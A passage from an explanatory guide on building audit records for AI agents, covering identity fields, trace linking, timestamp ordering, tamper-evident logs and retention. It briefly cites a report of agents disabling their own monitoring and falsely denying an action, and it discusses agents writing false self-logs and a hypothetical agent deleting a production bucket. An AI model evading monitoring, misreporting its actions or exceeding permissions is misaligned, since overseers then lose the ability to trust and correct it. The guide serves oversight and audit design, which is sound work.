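Next, a trustworthy program has to read the marker. When an engineer or an agent runs an AWS command, AWS's tools can call a small helper program to fetch credentials. Steele's helper checks for markers and reports what it finds to an identity provider, the system that authenticates users, which the company would run. To let the provider verify the source of the report, Steele points to App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27. With App Attest, a remote server can check cryptographically that a statement came from an unmodified copy of a program. Steele's demonstration also keeps the helper's private key in the Mac's Secure Enclave, a protected part of the hardware, where only the signed helper can use it.

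The identity provider then issues a signed token that names the user and, if the helper found a marker, the agent and its session. AWS exchanges the token for temporary credentials. In November 2026 AWS launched an enhanced version of trusted identity propagation, its system for carrying a user's identity between services. This version copies details about the agent into CloudTrail, which previously would not have recorded them.

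Steele published one of the resulting entries. Its ordinary identity fields describe a role called `agent-creds-demo`, which many people and agents could share. Two further groups of fields hold the attribution:

| Field | Value in Steele's entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| `onBehalfOf`: `subject` | `aidan` | The user for whom AWS carried out the request |
| `onBehalfOf`: `subjectType` | `user` | The kind of identity that the subject is |
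| `onBehalfOf`: `issuer` | Steele's identity provider | The system that vouched for the user |
| `transactionContext`: `agent` | `amp` | The coding agent that the helper detected |
| `transactionContext`: `agent_session` | An Amp thread identifier | The conversation to look up |
| `transactionContext`: `agent_evidence` | `env` | The basis for the detection, here the environment variables |

The entry also has the laptop's serial number in `transactionContext`. So `onBehalfOf` gives the principal, and `transactionContext` gives whatever the identity provider added about the circumstances, which in Steele's design includes the actor. AWS recorded what the identity provider had signed, without observing the agent, and the provider relied on the helper. That makes Steele's `agent_evidence` field valuable, because it shows that the word `amp` was based on a marker and not on a credential that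 belongs to the agent.

App Attest can confirm only that the genuine helper made the report, which may still be wrong. Steele calls the detection "best-effort", regards engineers' laptops as only semi-trusted, and says the design is meant more to improve operations than to lock things down. An AI system wrote the demonstration code, and Steele had not reviewed it closely. The post also suggests access rules that would let a person read certain files but refuse an agent working for that person. Given the limits of the detection, such a rule is best seen as protection against accidents. It could well have stopped a cooperative agent from running a bad clean-up script, but it would be weak protection on its own for data that no agent may ever touch.

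Under the five labels, a marker supports "agent", and its absence supports only "unknown". Steele's post describes a token that indicates either a human or an agent, but a helper's failure to find a marker does not establish that a human acted. A human's action can also be mislabeled as an agent's. Programs normally inherit environment variables from whatever started them, so a command that an engineer types into a terminal the agent opened could carry the agent's marker.

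The marker also does not show whether the engineer approved the command, so a separate approval record is still necessary. Steele mentions Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader, as a possible addition for sensitive roles. A fingerprint would show that someone at the laptop agreed to the use of the credentials, but not that they had read the script.

### How products record both identities

The `onBehalfOf` field is older than Steele's use of it. In October 2024, AWS (2024) announced that those of its services using a recent enough version of the log format would record a user's ID there if the user had signed in through IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes an earlier mechanism that passed along the user's identity for logging only, and recommends a newer one that services can also use to decide whether to allow the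 request.

AWS designed these features for people using applications, and some of its documentation still reflects that. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026), written for users of its machine-learning service, describes the logged identity as that of the specific user who performed an action. That description is wrong when an agent made the request, because `onBehalfOf` names the person the agent was working for, who may have done nothing. An investigator who finds `onBehalfOf` with no mention of an agent should treat the actor as unknown.

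AWS's *CloudTrail* (2025) describes a comparable field, `invokedByDelegate`, that marks actions by a vendor to which a customer has given temporary access. Readers can also find out which vendor account performed the actions. If the vendor's agent had deleted the bucket through such access, the log could have identified the vendor. The vendor only supplied a script, so the field would not appear.

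Agents that operate office programs by clicking and typing need a different kind of record. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) introduced desktops on which agents can work under existing identities from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts, with the same "audit attribution that apply to employees". On these desktops, the program that performs the action may be an insurer's twenty-year-old claims program, which logs whichever account signed in. The attribution helps if that account belongs to the agent, but using an employee's account would be impersonation again.

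In November 2026 AWS added an on-behalf-of login for agents that work for a particular employee. According to *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24, the agent enters the desktop with the employee's directory identity, permissions and group policies. The company's identity service authenticates the employee and the agent separately, and the record of the work includes both names. The claims program may still log only the employee, because the desktop presents that identity to it, so an investigator would also need the WorkSpaces record.

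A second addition, session replay, captures the screen just before each of the agent's actions on the desktop, assembles the images into a video, and adds an AI-written summary and a report. The files go to a storage bucket that the company chooses. The images are good evidence of what was on the screen when the agent acted, such as a warning that it ignored. They are weaker evidence of the result, which may appear only in the next image or not at all, so the claims program's own log is still needed to confirm that a payment went through. The summary can help a reviewer find the right minute of video, but it is another model's interpretation and shouldn't replace the images.

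AWS has also begun to address the earlier step of giving agents identities. On 1 December 2026 it announced IAM for agents, named after its permissions system, Identity and Access Management. *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026), drawing on Amazon's briefing and press coverage of the launch, reports that the feature is in preview and will give every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity with its own credentials. AWS says it aims to give an agent no more access than the person it works for. KBY Technologies could not establish how the new identities will relate to companies' existing roles. Until AWS documents this, a company cannot know which names CloudTrail will show and should not design its records around the feature.

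Datadog's audit trail records both parties but arranges them in a way that can surprise a reader. When one of its agents acts for a user, the agent's details go in the `usr` fields, where the user's details would normally be, and the user's go in `delegator`. The same two parties therefore appear under different names in different records:

| Record | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Token in the RFC 8693 format | `sub` | `act` |
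| Steele's CloudTrail entry | `onBehalfOf` | `transactionContext` |
| Datadog's audit trail | `delegator` | `usr` |

Searching Datadog's `usr.id` for the engineer returns only the actions that the log attributes directly to the engineer. Datadog also provides a query that searches for the engineer's ID in either field, which adds the actions agents took on the engineer's behalf. An investigator needs both results, because the agents' actions are the ones that appear only in the second.

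Datadog still marks actions by other makers' agents with a field called `is_mcp_call` if the agents connect through its MCP server. Each entry also links to other events from the same MCP session. The company's coding agent would be marked this way if it used the MCP server, but if it used an ordinary access key, its actions would look like anyone else's use of that key. A company that wants to recognise its agents in Datadog therefore has a reason to require them to use the MCP server and to stop issuing them keys.

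## Linking records by request and ordering them in time

The approval and the deletion in the earlier example were easy to compare because both entries contained the identifier `ap-2291`. Most entries about the same piece of work share no identifier. The engineer's instruction, the exchange with the vendor's agent and the deletion are in different logs, and an investigator who matches them by time and account name will sometimes match the wrong entries.

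### From separate entries to a tree

A trace identifier is a value that every system copies into its records of one request, so that a single search finds them all. To show which step led to which, each record also needs an identifier of its own and a parent identifier, which is the identifier of the step that called it. The following shortened entries from the clean-up all have the trace identifier `7c1e`:

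```
agent    id=a1  parent=none  engineer asks for unused storage to be removed
agent    id=b1  parent=a1    ask vendor's agent for help
agent    id=b2  parent=a1    run cleanup.sh
storage  id=c1  parent=b2    ListBuckets
storage  id=c2  parent=b2    DeleteBucket prod-invoices
```

Placing each entry under its parent produces a tree:

```
a1  engineer's request
├── b1  ask vendor's agent for help
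└── b2  run cleanup.sh
    ├── c1  ListBuckets
    └── c2  DeleteBucket prod-invoices
```

An investigator can start from the deletion, `c2`, and follow the parents up to the script and then to the engineer's request, regardless of the order in which the entries reached the company's log store.

Systems usually pass these identifiers to each other in the format of *Trace Context*, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2020. It defines an HTTP header, a labelled line sent with a web request:

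`traceparent: 00-7c1e5b0a94d24f3e8b6a2d9c0f17e543-5d20e7a1c3984bf6-01`

| Field | Value above | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `version` | `00` | The version of the header format |
| `trace-id` | `7c1e…e543` | The trace identifier, the same for the whole request |
| `parent-id` | `5d20…4bf6` | The identifier of the caller's current step |
| `trace-flags` | `01` | Whether the caller may have recorded trace data for this request |

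A service that receives the header generates a new identifier for its own step. It writes a record with the `trace-id`, its new identifier and, as the parent, the `parent-id` it received. If it calls another service, it sends a header with the same `trace-id` and its new identifier as the `parent-id`. Many companies do this with OpenTelemetry, an open-source set of libraries and data formats in which each recorded step is called a *span*.

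The identifiers are normally random numbers, so they don't show who made the request or what the caller may do. They also don't prove that an action belongs to a request, because any program can send any `traceparent` value. A program that copies another request's header will have its actions filed under that request. OpenTelemetry's baggage feature passes extra named values along with a request. A company could put the engineer's name there, but any program along the way could change it. The names of the actor and the principal should therefore come from the signed access token, and the trace identifier should be used only to find related records.

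A company should also record every consequential action in its audit log, whatever the value of the flag in the last field. Developers built tracing to find slow and failing requests, and they often keep only a small sample of traces for that purpose. An audit log that followed the same setting would lose most of its entries.

### Where the links break

The tree is complete only if every program passes the identifiers on. Five common situations interrupt it:

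| Situation | How it shows in the data | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A program retries a request | The service has two entries where the caller has one | Give each attempt its own identifier and number, and give all attempts a shared operation identifier |
| Sub-agents work in parallel | Calls appear directly under the main agent, or under the wrong helper | Give each helper its own identifier when it starts |
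| Work waits in a queue | One trace ends at the queue, and another starts later without a parent | Store the header in the queued message |
| A scheduled job runs | Each run starts a trace that leads to no person | Record the schedule's identifier and the request that created it |
| A tool drops the header | A call has nothing beneath it, and an unexplained trace starts elsewhere at about the same time | Fix the tool, or log the request identifier that the service returns |

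Retries can make a successful deletion look like a failure. If an agent deletes a bucket but the connection drops before the reply arrives, the agent tries again, and the service replies that the bucket doesn't exist. The service logs one success and one error, while the agent logs only the error. If the attempts are numbered, someone reading the logs can tell that both requests came from one decision and that the first deleted the bucket. OpenTelemetry's conventions for web requests already call for a new span, with a resend count, each time a program resends a request.

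A step can also have several causes. A program might take fifty messages from a queue and handle them together, or a main agent might wait for reports from three helpers before deciding what to delete. In both cases, no single message or report is the parent of the work. OpenTelemetry allows a span to have *links* to any number of other spans, in addition to its one parent, and links are the better way to record these causes.

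A scheduled job should start a new trace each time it runs, because a single trace covering a year of nightly runs would be too large to be useful. But each run still needs a reference to the request that created the job. If the engineer asked the agent in March to clean up storage every night, an investigator looking at a deletion in November would need to find that conversation.

In the bucket case, the link between the script and the storage service is the most likely to be missing. The agent ran the script in a terminal, where no HTTP header passes from one program to the next. OpenTelemetry defines an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, to carry the same information, but a vendor's clean-up script probably wouldn't read it. Even if the script sent the header, the cloud provider might not copy it into the audit log. AWS's CloudTrail instead records a request identifier that AWS also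 returns to the caller, so a caller that logs the identifier can match the two entries exactly. Steele's solution puts the agent's session identifier in the signed information behind the credentials. This works even if the script doesn't support tracing, provided it obtains its credentials through the helper program.

An entry may have no parent because a link was broken or because it is the true start of a request. A company can tell these apart by deciding which systems may start a trace, such as the agent's chat window and the job scheduler, and treating a parentless entry from any other system as a fault. If an entry has a parent identifier that matches no record, this suggests the parent record is missing or delayed. When an investigator has to fill a gap by matching times and account names, the reconstructed tree should mark that link as inferred.

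### What timestamps can settle

Suppose the engineer noticed what the agent was doing and pressed a stop button. The laptop logged the click at 14:07:31.210, and the storage service logged the deletion 130 milliseconds (ms) later, at 14:07:31.340. The two times come from different clocks, so the agent may have deleted the bucket before the engineer pressed the button, even though the deletion's timestamp is later.

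If the laptop's clock may be wrong by up to e1 in either direction, an event that it stamps t1 happened somewhere between t1 − e1 and t1 + e1. The same holds for the storage service's reading t2 and its error e2. The deletion certainly came after the click only if the earliest possible time of the deletion is later than the latest possible time of the click:

t2 − e2 > t1 + e1, which is the same as t2 − t1 > e1 + e2

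If each clock can be off by up to 150 ms, two readings must differ by more than 300 ms to establish which event came first. The click happened between 31.060 and 31.360 seconds past 14:07, and the deletion between 31.190 and 31.490, so either could have come first. If the storage service had stamped the deletion 14:07:31.520, the gap would have been 310 ms and the click would certainly have come first.

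An agent can make multiple requests in 300 ms. Its AI model may need a second or more to choose each step, but a script that is already running doesn't wait for the model. If each request takes 40 ms, a script can make seven in a row in that time, and several helpers working in parallel can make many more.

More accurate clocks make events easier to order, but two machines' readings must still differ by more than the sum of their clock errors to show which event came first. Clocks in a cloud provider's data centre may be accurate to within a millisecond, while the clock on a laptop that has just woken from sleep can be wrong by seconds until it synchronises. If the storage service's error fell to 1 ms and the laptop's stayed at 150 ms, the readings would still have to differ by more than 151 ms. A company therefore needs to record how well each machine's clock was synchronised, especially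 for laptops.

Timestamps may also be less precise than the clocks that produce them. The original log entry for the deletion gives the time as `14:07:31Z`. If the service dropped the fraction of a second, its clock could have read anything from 31.000 to just under 32.000, and with 150 ms of clock error the true time was between 30.850 and 32.150. Systems also differ in whether they record when a request arrives, when it completes or when the log entry is written. The approval at 14:06:58 still clearly came before the deletion, because about 33 seconds separate them, but the order can be uncertain when an approval, a withdrawal of access and an action fall within the same second.

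Two readings from one clock are easier to compare because they usually share the same error. But if the clock jumps backwards when it synchronises, it can give a later event an earlier time. A sequence number that rises by one with each entry avoids this problem, and a gap in the numbers shows that an entry is missing.

### Recovering the order from cause and effect

Lamport, a computer scientist, showed in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) how to order some events without relying on clocks. Event A *happened before* event B if one of the following holds:

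- Both occurred in the same process, and A came first.
- A was the sending of a message, and B was its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from A to B.

If no chain leads from either event to the other, the events are *concurrent* in Lamport's sense, and neither could have influenced the other through these messages. Sequence numbers give the order of events within each process, and trace and parent identifiers link the sending of a request to its receipt.

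Suppose the coding agent ran on a company server and the logs contained these entries:

| Log | Sequence number | Clock reading | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 88 | 14:07:31.210 | The engineer presses stop |
| Agent | 412 | 14:07:31.430 | The agent sends the delete request |
| Storage service | 9051 | 14:07:31.340 | The service deletes the bucket |
| Agent | 413 | 14:07:31.490 | The agent receives the reply |
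| Agent | 414 | 14:07:31.510 | The agent receives the stop instruction |

The service deleted the bucket before it replied, and the agent received that reply before it received the stop instruction. So the deletion happened before the agent knew that the engineer wanted it to stop, regardless of any clock errors. We still can't tell whether the engineer clicked before or after the deletion, because no chain connects the two events. But the order in which the agent received the instruction and sent the request is more useful for judging its conduct.

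If entry 414 had come before entry 412, the click would have led to the stop instruction's arrival, and the agent would then have sent the delete request. That sequence would establish that the agent deleted the bucket after receiving an instruction to stop, even if the storage service's clock recorded an earlier time for the deletion than for the click.

Knowing that one event caused another can also reveal clock errors. In the table, the timestamps place the bucket's deletion 90 ms before the agent sent the request, which is impossible. By the agent's clock, the deletion must have occurred between 31.430 and 31.490. The storage service recorded it at 31.340, so its clock was between 90 and 150 ms behind the agent's. An investigator can add 120 ms to the service's other timestamps from around that time and compare them with the agent's to within 30 ms, rather than 300 ms.

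All of this depends on complete and accurate logs. An agent that writes its own entries could record the stop instruction late or leave it out. A gateway could log when it forwarded the instruction, but proving receipt would still require an acknowledgement from the agent.

### Recording what each step used

The order of events can show that the vendor's script arrived before the deletion, but so did everything else the agent had read by then. The tree doesn't show where the script that ran came from either. Asking the vendor's agent for help (`b1`) and running the script (`b2`) are separate branches under the engineer's request, and neither entry shows that the script in `b2` was the file returned in `b1`.

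Connecting them requires records of data as well as calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for this that extends PROV, a W3C standard for describing where data came from. PROV describes *entities*, such as files, and the *activities* that use or generate them. In PROV, an *agent* is any responsible party, including a person or organisation. In *PROV-AGENT*, a prompt or a model's response is an entity, and running a tool or calling an AI model is an activity.

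For the deleted bucket, the records would show that the exchange with the vendor's agent generated `cleanup.sh` and that the terminal command used it. Matching cryptographic hashes of the file in both records would confirm that nobody had changed the script in between. Souza and colleagues built their system for scientific work spread across laboratory devices, cloud services and supercomputers, where one agent's mistake can become another agent's input. An investigator can follow the links from a bad result back to the data behind it or forward to everything that used the result.

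These links still don't show why a model made a choice. If the agent had read twenty documents before writing its own clean-up script, the record could list all twenty as inputs but could not show which one led the agent to choose `prod-invoices`.

### A proposed common format for audit records

Each company can invent its own fields for all these links, but then records from different products won't fit together. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a shared format. Their draft, now at version 01, is a submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It defines four types of record:

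| Record type | What it covers | Example from the clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The engineer's request, and the vendor's agent's reply with the script |
| Action | An operation, recorded at the boundary where it took effect | The deletion of `prod-invoices` |
| Delegation | One party giving authority to another, with its scope and limits | The coding agent handing the deletion to a storage agent |
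| Authorisation transition | A change in what an actor may do, including grants, approvals, withdrawals and expiry | The engineer's approval adding permission to delete a bucket |

The reply from the vendor's agent belongs in an interaction record because the vendor's agent received no authority. An approval can appear in both an interaction record, which preserves what the engineer said, and an authorisation-transition record, which shows how the agent's permissions changed as a result.

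The records are joined by a shared *audit context*, which contains a trace identifier, a reference to an earlier event, the actor and any party the actor is working for. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider W3C's trace format a possible basis but write that it would need extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. They suggest new headers such as `Audit-Trace-ID`, `Audit-Actor` and `Audit-On-Behalf-Of`. Alternatively, the context could go inside the access token.

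A caller can change an identifier in an ordinary header, but a service can detect changes to one in a signed token. However, an agent may use one token for many calls, and a parent identifier in the token would be the same for all of them. Such a token could link twenty deletions to the conversation that led to them but could not show which tool call produced each one. A company could use both, putting the conversation's identifier in the token and the immediate parent's identifier in a header.

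The draft's worked example concerns a calendar. A user, `user-123`, has an agent, `agent-42`, create an event. The audit context in the sample token has a trace identifier, a parent identifier and a delegation chain. The parent identifier, `int-001`, refers to the interaction that prompted the action. The chain lists the user first and the agent second, so it is easier to read than the nested `act` claims in a token. Three sample records follow, all with the trace identifier `trace-abc`:

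| Time | Record | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Action `act-456` | `int-001` | `agent-42` creates a calendar event for `user-123`, with permission to write to the calendar |
| 10:01 | Delegation `del-789` | `act-456` | `agent-42` gives `agent-sub-1` permission to send email until 10:30 |
| 10:02 | Authorisation transition `auth-001` | `int-002` | `user-123` approves a change from reading the calendar to reading and writing |

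These samples are illustrations with placeholder field names, and Kühlewind and Birkholz probably did not intend them as the history of one task. Read as a single history, though, they illustrate two checks an auditor could make with such records. The first is whether the actor had permission at the time of each action. The agent wrote to the calendar at 10:00, but the user approved writing only at 10:02. Ordinary clock error would not explain a two-minute gap, so either a record of an earlier grant is missing or the agent acted without permission. The second check is whether each delegator had the authority it passed on. The agent gave its sub-agent permission to send email, but none of the samples shows that the agent had that permission itself.

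Those checks depend on the order of events. If the company withdrew the agent's access within 300 ms of the deletion, timestamps might not show which came first. The draft proposes an `Audit-Auth-State` header, which carries a reference to the current state of the permissions. If the storage service checked that state and logged the reference, an investigator would know which permissions the service had relied on.

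The draft has some inconsistencies that a final standard would have to resolve. In the sample token, `sub` names the agent and there is no `act` claim. Elsewhere, the draft describes a human user as the `sub` of every token issued for the task and puts the signed delegation chain in `act`. If a company copied the sample, searching `sub` for an employee would miss the work agents did for that employee. The draft is also inconsistent about who records actions. In one passage the agent does, while in another, tools and services record each request as they observed it, "not as reported by the Agent".

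A trace identifier that helps investigators also makes it easier to follow a person's activity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could use shared identifiers to connect what someone does in unrelated parts of life. An agent's records can be especially revealing because they may include the person's goals and constraints as well as the actions taken. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier when it doesn't need to link its records with those of other services, or encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. Inside a company, restricting who may search by trace identifier also helps limit this kind of tracking.

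The proposal is still an individual draft with no formal standing. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) records that the IETF received a request for a first session on the subject in May 2026 and declined it on 6 July. The subject later got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the work's scope and charter, and one of the use cases was enterprise cloud provisioning, which is close to the engineer's clean-up. Such a session lets participants discuss whether to form a working group, but it does not adopt a draft.

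A company that needs linked records now can use `traceparent` to link them and the `act` claim to identify the actor, since both are already published. It can add its own fields for approvals and permission changes. If it keeps the draft's four record types separate from the start, converting the records to a later standard should be fairly easy, even if every field name changes.

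## Protecting the records and keeping them long enough

In the stop-button example, the evidence that the coding agent sent the delete request before it received the stop instruction came from the agent's own log. Such a log may be incomplete because the agent crashed or wasn't programmed to record a particular step. It may also be false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. Companies can protect their records in several ways, each with a different weakness.

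### A recorder separate from the agent

The simplest way to protect the record of an agent's actions is to have another program write it. Kühlewind and Birkholz call for an auditing service separate from the user, the agent and the tools whose actions it records. They accept that an agent's records of its own actions can be useful, but do not think such records alone can settle a dispute with a third party.

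The agent's credentials must not give it access to the system that records its actions. If the coding agent has the same access as an engineer who administers the company's cloud account, it may be able to delete an audit log stored in that account. The company can prevent this by sending the log to a second account, where neither the engineer nor the agent has permission to change or delete anything.

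If the recorder is separate from the agent, an investigator knows the agent did not write the evidence about itself. But the record may be incomplete, since a gateway misses calls that bypass it. The people who run the recorder may also have a motive to alter the records, as the company's administrators might in a dispute with the vendor. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

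### Signatures

A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered a log entry since the recorder signed it. The recorder computes the signature from the entry and a private key that it keeps secret. It publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature fits the entry. If someone changes `prod-invoices` to `logs-2023` in a signed entry, the check fails. Developers also use digital signatures on code changes.

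A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly that entry, but not that the entry is true. If the agent wrongly reports that the bucket was empty and the recorder signs the report, the signature is still valid. The signer can also put any time on an entry, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. If each signature covers only one entry, someone can delete an entry without invalidating the other signatures.

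A signature may fail to verify after its expiry date even though the signed item is still valid (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*). A company should therefore keep its public keys, and a record of when each was in use, for as long as it keeps the log entries.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes deletions and changes visible by calculating each entry's hash from its contents and the previous entry's hash. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a much simpler one shows the principle. It multiplies the previous chain value by 3, adds a number that stands for the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

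| Entry | Number | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Engineer asks for unused storage to be removed | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Vendor's script arrives | 25 | 3 × 12 + 25 = 61 |
| 3. Agent deletes `prod-invoices` | 31 | 3 × 61 + 31 = 214, so 14 |
| 4. Agent reports that it has finished | 46 | 3 × 14 + 46 = 88 |

Suppose an auditor writes down the final value, 88. Someone later edits entry 3 to name `logs-2023`, which changes the entry's number from 31 to 68. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the third value is 3 × 61 + 68 = 251, so 51, and the fourth is 3 × 51 + 46 = 199, so 99. This does not match 88, so the auditor knows the log has changed.

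The auditor's copy of the final value is essential because a person who controls the log can edit entry 3 and recalculate everything after it. A chain that ends in 99 is as consistent as one that ends in 88. Removing the fourth entry also leaves a valid chain, which ends in 14. The recorder should therefore regularly send its latest value to someone who cannot change the log. Entries added since the last copy was sent do not yet have this protection.

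If a hash had only 100 possible values, a forger could easily find a different entry with the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

To check one entry against the final value of a chain, an auditor has to recalculate every later entry. A Merkle tree makes this quicker by combining the entries in pairs, then combining the results. With the same rule and the same four entries, the tree looks like this:

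```
         22
       /    \
     61      39
    /  \    /  \
  12   25  31   46
```

The value at the top, the *root*, is 22, the last two digits of 3 × 61 + 39 = 222. If someone changes entry 3 from 31 to 68, the 39 becomes 50 and the root becomes 33. An auditor who has the original tree can see that the left half still gives 61, so the change must be in the right half. An auditor who has only the root can confirm that the original entry 3 belongs in the log by asking for two other values, 46 and 61, and recalculating the root. For a log with a million entries, the auditor would need only about 20 values.

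Neither structure can reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the recorder never received the deletion, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The company could find the omission only by comparing the log with another source, such as a storage service that lists 20 deletions when the recorder has 19.

### Receipts from a transparency log

A transparency log is an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry. In June 2026 the IETF published a standard design for such logs, by Birkholz and colleagues, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). They wrote it with software products in mind, for statements such as lists of components or the results of security tests. It accepts statements of any type, and Kühlewind and Birkholz propose using it for agents' audit records. Registration takes four steps:

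1. The recorder signs an entry and sends it to the transparency service.
2. The service checks the entry against its registration policy, which might specify who may register entries.
3. The service adds the entry to its log.
4. The service returns a receipt, which is signed proof that the log includes the entry.

Birkholz and colleagues compare the process to notarisation. A receipt proves that the entry existed in that exact form when the service registered it. If an administrator later rewrites the record of the deletion, the receipt will match only the original. But the service does not check whether the statement is true, and it issues no receipt for an entry it never receives.

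The service could also show one history to the company and another to the vendor, which the standard calls *equivocation*. Auditors can detect this if they compare the proofs they have received. Companies that do not want to rely on one service can register their records with several and check that the histories agree, as Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest.

The company should register its entries quickly, because the receipt doesn't protect against changes made before registration. If it registers them once a day, an administrator may have almost a day to alter them. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to register consequential records before the records leave the environment that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

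### Attestation

Attestation is signed evidence of which software, in which configuration, produced a record. The usual model is RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), which the IETF published in 2023. A machine measures its software, for example by hashing the program files, and signs the measurements with a protected key. A separate verifier compares the measurements with the expected values and issues a result, which the recorder can attach to an audit entry.

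In the bucket case, attestation could show that the recorder was an unmodified copy of the program and that deletion logging was on. But the program could still have bugs, and, as with Apple's App Attest, a genuine program can pass on false information. The company could also use attestation to identify the coding agent's software and settings.

"Attestation" has more than one meaning, so a buyer should ask what a vendor means by it. Birkholz and colleagues quote two definitions from US government guidance. One is a digital signature over measurements stored securely in hardware. The other is a statement that something meets specified requirements, which could be little more than a signed promise. Kühlewind and Birkholz allow for evidence of different strengths, including an agent's signed statements about itself, and suggest recording when no evidence was available.

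A company that can afford only one of these protections should probably choose the separate recorder, because the others preserve whatever the recorder writes, including its mistakes. Sending the latest hash to an outside party is a cheap next step. The company can reserve individual receipts for actions such as deletions, payments and changes to permissions.

### What *Auditable Agents* measured

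Intact records can still lack the information an investigator needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, a position paper from April 2026, set out five conditions that records must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict:

| Dimension | The auditor's question | How the bucket records might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a deletion but not which bucket |
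| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits that the engineer had refused an earlier request |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action followed the rules? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the engineer |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed |

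Nian and colleagues allow three results for policy checkability: the action complied with the rule, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. Suppose a company requires approval before anyone deletes a production bucket. If the log has no approval field, the auditor cannot tell whether a deletion followed that rule, no matter how many events the log contains. Many companies would be tempted to count the deletion as compliant because they had found no violation.

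They also rank integrity on four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The ranking is useful for comparing products, but a log can reach the top level with separately signed entries and no chain, and someone could then delete an entry without leaving a trace. It is safer to ask for both signatures and a chain.

The paper gives three kinds of evidence. The first is a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with a code-checking tool called Agent Audit. Agent Audit produced 617 security findings and rated 269 critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool function accepted input from the AI model without checking it.

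Those numbers don't directly measure auditability, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a system with such weaknesses can't produce trustworthy records. That is true if an attacker can use the weakness to change the log, but a separate recorder could log a malicious command accurately. Some of the projects are also mainly for research, so the results may not represent commercial products.

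Second, they report tests of Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run and writes signed, hash-chained records. It works with 14 agent frameworks. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 ms. The delay was at most 14.7 ms for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 ms for 99%.

This is strong evidence that good records need not make agents noticeably slower. Nian and colleagues say an AI model takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. An agent that makes 200 tool calls might spend about 1.7 seconds on the checks and at least 200 seconds waiting for the model. The 1.7 seconds does not include any time a person spends reviewing calls. The perfect score against 48 chosen attacks is weaker evidence, since real attackers can adapt.

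Aegis would also have left gaps in the bucket case. It records the session and the agent that made a call, but not the whole chain of people and agents behind the request. Like a gateway, it could miss requests that the vendor's script sent directly to the storage service.

Third, the paper examines what an auditor can recover when logs are missing. Its method adds faint statistical signals to the text each agent generates, and an auditor with the right keys can later use them to work out which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of *tokens*, the small pieces of text models produce, to the correct agent. In a harder test without any agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21% and 24%, which is too low to blame anyone for a mistake, though other methods reached at most 4%. An auditor also cannot tell from the signals whether a deletion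 took place or followed the rules, so they do not replace a log.

### How long to keep records

The company also has to keep its records long enough. The organisations that hold parts of the evidence delete them on different schedules. A model provider may delete prompts and responses after a few weeks, and under some business contracts it keeps none. AWS's standard CloudTrail event history covers 90 days, so customers who want to keep entries longer have to copy them to their own storage.

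Suppose the coding agent had copied the invoices to an outside address on 12 November instead of deleting them, and nobody noticed until March. If the model provider kept prompts for 30 days, the cloud provider kept its history for 90 days and the company's gateway kept its log for six months, only the gateway's log would be left. It might show the command that started the script, but not the engineer's request or the individual copies. The company can reconstruct the whole incident only for as long as the shortest retention period among the records it needs.

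Scheduled jobs need longer retention periods. In the earlier example of a nightly clean-up, the original conversation was eight months old by the time of the deletion. A company can keep the instruction for as long as the job exists, plus its usual retention period. It should also be able to suspend automatic deletion of relevant records, including those held by vendors, as soon as someone reports an incident.

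### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use.

The Act also sets minimum retention periods. *Providers* develop AI systems, or have them developed, and market them under their own names. According to *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, they must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation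 that financial law requires.

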